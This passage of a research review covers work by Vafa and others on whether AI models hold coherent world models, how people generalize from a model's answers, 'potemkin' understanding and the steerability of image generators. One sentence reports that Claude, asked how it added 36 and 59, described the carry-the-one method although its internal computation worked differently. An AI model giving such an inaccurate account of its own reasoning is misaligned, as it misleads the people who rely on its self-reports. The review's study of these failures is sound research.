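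If this argument is right, failing the inductive bias probe doesn't prove that the original model lacked the physics. The failure still matters to anyone who plans to fine-tune the model, which was the use Vafa and colleagues had in mind. They had already partly answered the argument in their 2025 paper, where they noted that a representation may contain several possible versions of the state and that probing the representation can't show which one the model uses.

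In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accepted that the model had failed and looked for the causes. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and at the start of training the model had no information about which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, so a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud in its representation. Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers solved that problem but let small errors build up over a long prediction. Adding random noise to the training data reduced those errors.

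Even then, the model's method was closer to Kepler's than to Newton's. When the model could use the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the R² for the force was only about 0.9. When it could use only the last two positions, the R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse. Under Newton's laws, two positions are enough to predict the next one because they give the planet's location and velocity. But the model with the longer history made better predictions, so training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler's method.

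These results show that a transformer can represent Newtonian forces if its designers limit its input, which narrows the original claim. They also weaken Internò and colleagues' case, because their correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of about 0.83, and even a model that mainly fitted ellipses had a higher R² in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is rough, because the planets in Liu's experiments all orbited the same star and the model had no masses to learn. Liu's group also relied on linear probes and didn't check whether their Newtonian model would adapt well to new tasks.

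### A harder test with chess

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, objected to the 2024 test's "ad hoc probability threshold parameter". In their own test, a program plays legal chess moves against a model and tries to provoke an illegal reply. Only the move the model actually makes counts, so the test needs no threshold. The method also works for worlds too complicated for the 2024 test. But it is less demanding, because a model could pass without allowing every legal move. Balogh and Jelasity defend this by pointing out that, in general, no method can learn from examples alone to allow every valid sequence and nothing else.

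None of their 24 models passed, including some whose moves were legal more than 99.9% of the time in ordinary games. This supports the 2024 paper's main claim and extends it to chess. Against a model trained on 10 million random games, their strongest opponent forced an illegal move in 97% of games. Random moves did so in 67%, and one of Vafa's detours, which picks the legal move that the model rates least likely, did so in 52%. The 2024 experiments may therefore have understated how fragile the models were.

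Random training data didn't have the clear advantage it had in Manhattan and Othello. The strongest opponent succeeded in fewer than 40% of games against a model trained on 16 million human games, but in 86% when the games began with 60 random moves. Much of the model's apparent reliability therefore came from staying in familiar positions.

Balogh and Jelasity also trained probes to read the board from the models' representations. In one set of games, about 86% of the illegal moves by the model trained on 10 million random games were also illegal on the board the probe read out. The representation contained enough information to rule those moves out, but the model made them anyway. This supports Vafa's caution about probes. Even if a probe could read a force from the orbit model, the model might not use it.

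## Do language models fail in ways that people can anticipate?

On a recent version of his homepage, Vafa writes that models without coherent world models can still help if they are "effective based on how people use them". For example, a driver could safely follow the taxi model's directions if the driver knew to ignore them after a detour. People therefore need to know where a model is likely to fail. Vafa and co-authors have studied whether people can anticipate these failures, using a survey, a test of concepts and experiments with image generators. The models often failed where a person with the same apparent abilities would probably succeed, although the researchers never gave people the test of concepts.

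### What people infer from one answer

People can't test a language model on every question before relying on it, so they ask a few and extrapolate. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this the human generalization function. It maps a question and the model's answer to a person's belief about whether the model would answer another question correctly. Someone who sees a model answer a college physics question may expect it to manage elementary maths, but probably learns nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

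These beliefs matter because people use them to choose which questions to give a model. In the paper's example, one model can answer every arithmetic question and nothing else. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model is at least as good on every question, but a user may conclude that it can do all of mathematics. If that user asks it the three kinds of question equally often, a third of its answers will be wrong. A user who gives the first model only arithmetic will get no wrong answers. The second model gives more right answers in total, so the choice between them depends on how much harm a mistake does.

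The paper proves that such a reversal is possible whenever one model is at least as good as another on every question and neither is always right or always wrong. Some way of choosing questions will then make the weaker model do better. To find out whether people really choose questions that way, the researchers ran a survey on Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants.

Each person estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. In a pilot with random pairs of questions, people usually didn't change their estimates, so the researchers ran the main survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that were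 more likely to change people's estimates. They ended up with 18,972 examples, including 492 test pairs, each judged by at least eight people.

People's revisions were fairly predictable. Given one test pair that changed people's minds and one that didn't, BERT identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-4 with ten examples in its prompt and 60% for a method based only on whether the model's answer was correct. BERT also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

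The researchers then scored how well people's expectations would fit the answers of eight models. If a person gives a model a probability b of answering correctly, a correct answer adds b points and a wrong answer adds α × (1 − b). The score is the total divided by the highest possible total. A larger α makes misplaced confidence lower the score more. Each α represents a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so α is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 99 for 99%.

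At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569, and Alpaca (7B), a much smaller model, had the lowest, 0.466. At 99%, Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4, 0.392 to 0.379. Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. In one case, Llama-2 (70B) correctly tracked football players as they swapped positions. This made people more confident that it would correctly answer a nearly identical question, which it got wrong.

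The reversal is very small, however. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions that a model gets wrong. All eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, which means that people would have given each model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so chance could explain a difference of 0.013. The researchers also used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs. In addition, a user with a 99% threshold wouldn't rely on a model that they thought had a 60% chance of being right. There is better support for the finding that people overestimated every model's chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, whatever its size.

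All eight models are now obsolete. The survey also showed people only one answer at a time, while daily users see hundreds, and Vafa and colleagues expected that people's generalizations might change with experience. Later models have been uneven too. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a 2025 study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to arithmetic problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse on the altered problems.

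### Exams made for people

Teachers also generalize from a few answers, and this usually works with people. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, attribute this to the limited number of ways people misunderstand a concept. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a few well-chosen questions will reveal it.

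The paper calls the smallest set of questions that does this a keystone. A person who answers all of them correctly must understand the concept, because no misunderstanding that people have would produce those answers. But a language model might misunderstand the concept in ways people don't and still answer every keystone question correctly. The paper calls such a model's wrong answers to other questions potemkins, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

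Mancoridis and colleagues therefore argue that exams made for people are valid for language models only if models misunderstand things in the ways people do. "Only if" is slightly too strong, because an exam might also happen to reveal a model's unusual misunderstandings. But there is no reason to assume it will, since its designers had people's mistakes in mind.

In one of their examples, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it then had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". The researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", and it correctly said no.

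To find out how common this is, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked each model to apply the concepts it had defined correctly by classifying examples, generating new ones that met certain constraints, and editing examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The table gives the share of wrong answers on these tasks.

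| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 28% | 40% | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues report these results as potemkin rates of 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for each of the other tasks. They double the classifying rate because a model could get half the yes-or-no questions right by guessing, so a rate of 1 means the model did no better than chance. Another version of the paper gives an overall classifying rate of 0.44, which looks like an error, since the rates for its seven models average 0.55.

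### Would people do better?

The argument depends on how people would answer, but Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks. They judged for themselves that someone who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes, and included selected examples to support that judgement.

That judgement is convincing for the rhyme, but less so for some of the other tasks. In game theory, an outcome is Pareto optimal if no player could do better without another doing worse. In one task, models had to construct a game with nine outcomes, with a specified number of them Pareto optimal, and the instructions could also forbid repeated numbers. A student who understands the concept could easily make a mistake on this task. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL got every generating task in game theory wrong, while no model got more than 27% wrong on psychological biases. Task difficulty probably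 explains part of that gap. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 graded edits, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects game theory.

The right answers were also sometimes a matter of opinion. In the task on classifying biases, three psychologists judged whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a particular bias, and the researchers took the majority view as correct even if one psychologist disagreed.

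A post on the LessWrong forum, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, also criticised the lack of a human comparison. Its author pointed out that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and complained that the doubling made the results harder to interpret. When trying to undo the doubling, the author also mistakenly halved the generating and editing rates, which the paper hadn't doubled. Despite these criticisms, the author guessed that people would make fewer mistakes than the models.

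Mancoridis and colleagues had partly anticipated the point about memorising. They simulated longer exams, in which a model had to define a concept and classify several examples correctly, and found that passing a longer exam predicted later success only slightly better than passing a shorter one. But they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it answered ten more questions correctly, and a model that was right 95% of the time would meet that standard only about 60% of the time.

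### Consistent mistakes and inconsistent ones

A model that consistently applied a wrong definition would at least be predictable. To test for this consistency, the researchers had nine models produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model, in a separate conversation, to classify what it had produced. GPT-4o disagreed with itself 32% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31%, and OpenAI's o3-mini less than 2%. The paper doubles these figures as well, and the average after doubling is 0.22.

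Mancoridis and colleagues concluded that potemkins come from both incoherence and wrong ideas about concepts. However, the more consistent models were not reliably more accurate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the fewest mistakes in generating and editing but was among the least consistent. DeepSeek-R1 was inconsistent only 2% of the time but got 52% of its edits wrong. Users therefore can't reliably find a model's mistakes by checking whether its answers are consistent.

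The researchers also developed an automated test that works for any subject. When a model answers an MMLU question correctly, it has to write five related questions, answer them and grade its answers. It also has to write a version of each answer with a subtle error and grade that. In one case, a model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. The models' grades were wrong about 31% of the time on average, which the researchers double to get a potemkin rate of 0.62.

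Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound, because the test misses wrong answers that the model approves. But the test can also overcount, because a model that tries to add an error and fails is penalised for approving an answer that is still correct. A single multiple-choice question is also a weak keystone, since a model can guess the answer.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, object to calling the model's understanding an illusion. They argue that a language model's output comes from many mechanisms working in parallel, some more reliable than others. In the rhyme example, GPT-4o could explain the rule and recognise a violation, so its understanding wasn't entirely an illusion. The mechanism for handling rhyme may have been inactive while the model wrote the poem, or other mechanisms may have overridden it. Wrong answers alone can't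 show which of these happened, or whether the model lacked the right mechanism.

They support this with studies of models' internal workings. In one, language models failed at balancing parentheses, but their accuracy rose from almost zero to nearly 100% when researchers amplified the more reliable mechanisms. In another, Claude added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it did this, it described the carry-the-one method taught in school. Queloz and Beckmann make a similar case about the taxi model. With a colleague, they found an accurate map of Manhattan inside it and traced its mistakes on detours to a fault in how it located the car on the map.

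The two sides mostly agree on what matters to someone deciding whether to trust a model. Queloz and Beckmann also think that a model that succeeds at one task, such as explaining a rule, may still fail at another, such as following it. The two sides disagree about whether such a failure shows that the model lacks understanding. That question matters more to developers, who might be able to strengthen a mechanism that already exists.

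The potemkin benchmark has no known published results for models from 2026, but *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) measured a related gap in newer models, between how well they judged whether an answer was acceptable and how well they listed the acceptable answers themselves. On algorithmic tasks where the models had to answer immediately, GPT-5.1 was 26 percentage points better at judging, and Claude Opus 4.8 was 8 points better. When they could reason first, the gaps fell to 0.8 and 3.5 points. Reasoning might therefore reduce potemkins too, although DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons before it answers, was one of the two worst models at editing in 2025.

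### Getting a model to produce what it can produce

People may also fail to anticipate how a model will respond to their instructions. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, distinguish what a model is able to produce from what a user can get it to produce, which they call steerability. They divide a user's disappointment into two parts:

best possible result − user's result = (best possible result − model's best result) + (model's best result − user's result)

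The first part is the producibility gap, and the second is the steerability gap. An image generator that can't draw hands has a producibility gap. If it can draw exactly the picture a user has in mind, but none of the user's prompts produce it, it has a steerability gap. Most benchmarks for image generators measure only the quality and variety of their images.

Researchers usually can't measure the steerability gap, because they don't know what a user has in mind or whether the model could produce it. Vafa and colleagues solved both problems by having a model generate an image, then asking people to get the same model to reproduce it. The study covered 10 image generators and 554 target images. The 277 participants each had five attempts per image, and other people rated the results.

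The raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory and were "very satisfied" with only 10%. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In 54% of cases, raters thought that a person's first prompt described the target better than it described the image the model produced, so the prompts weren't always at fault.

Some of the improvement over the five attempts seems to have been luck. The researchers had a language model rewrite people's first prompts without seeing the target or any of the images. The best of these blind rewrites achieved 52% of people's improvement with the same number of attempts, and 87% with 20 attempts. People apparently learned little about how the image generator would respond to a change in wording.

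A smaller study with five language models had similar results. People tried to get a model to rewrite a news headline so that it matched a target, and raters were very satisfied only 17% of the time. The rules made this artificially hard, because people couldn't use words from the target unless they were also in the original headline. Copying a particular image is also unusual, because someone who wants a picture for a presentation would normally accept many different ones. The 60% figure therefore doesn't measure the failure rate in everyday use.

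Limiting what a model can do is an easy way to make it more steerable, but a model that could produce only one image would be perfectly steerable and almost useless. Vafa and colleagues instead tried changing how people give instructions. After the first prompt, the model offered two variations on its image, and the user chose one or kept the current image. A program trained on simulated users set how different the variations were, based on the number of rounds so far and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion.

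In an experiment with 500 people, this more than doubled the average improvement between the first and last images, from 0.025 to 0.053 on a measure of similarity to the target. For abstract tile patterns, which are hard to describe in words, the improvement rose from 0.029 to 0.072. The share of people whose last image was better than their first rose from 55% to 74% for ordinary images and from 56% to 71% for tiles. The experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator from 2022. The researchers used the same similarity measure to train the program and judge the results, which may have favoured their method. Human ratings of the final images would be a fairer test.

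### Public statements on AI safety

Vafa's known public statements related to AI safety concern evaluation and reliability. Vafa writes on the homepage that the work aims to make AI models more robust in "high-stakes settings", and the abstract for the talk at the University of Waterloo describes a broader agenda of building models "that do what we think they do". In the 2024 paper on people's expectations, Vafa and colleagues say they want a model's abilities to match what people expect of it, so that nobody relies on it for medical advice in areas where it is inaccurate. They distinguish this goal from the more common one of aligning models with human values. They also warn that someone could use their framework to deploy a language model for harmful purposes.
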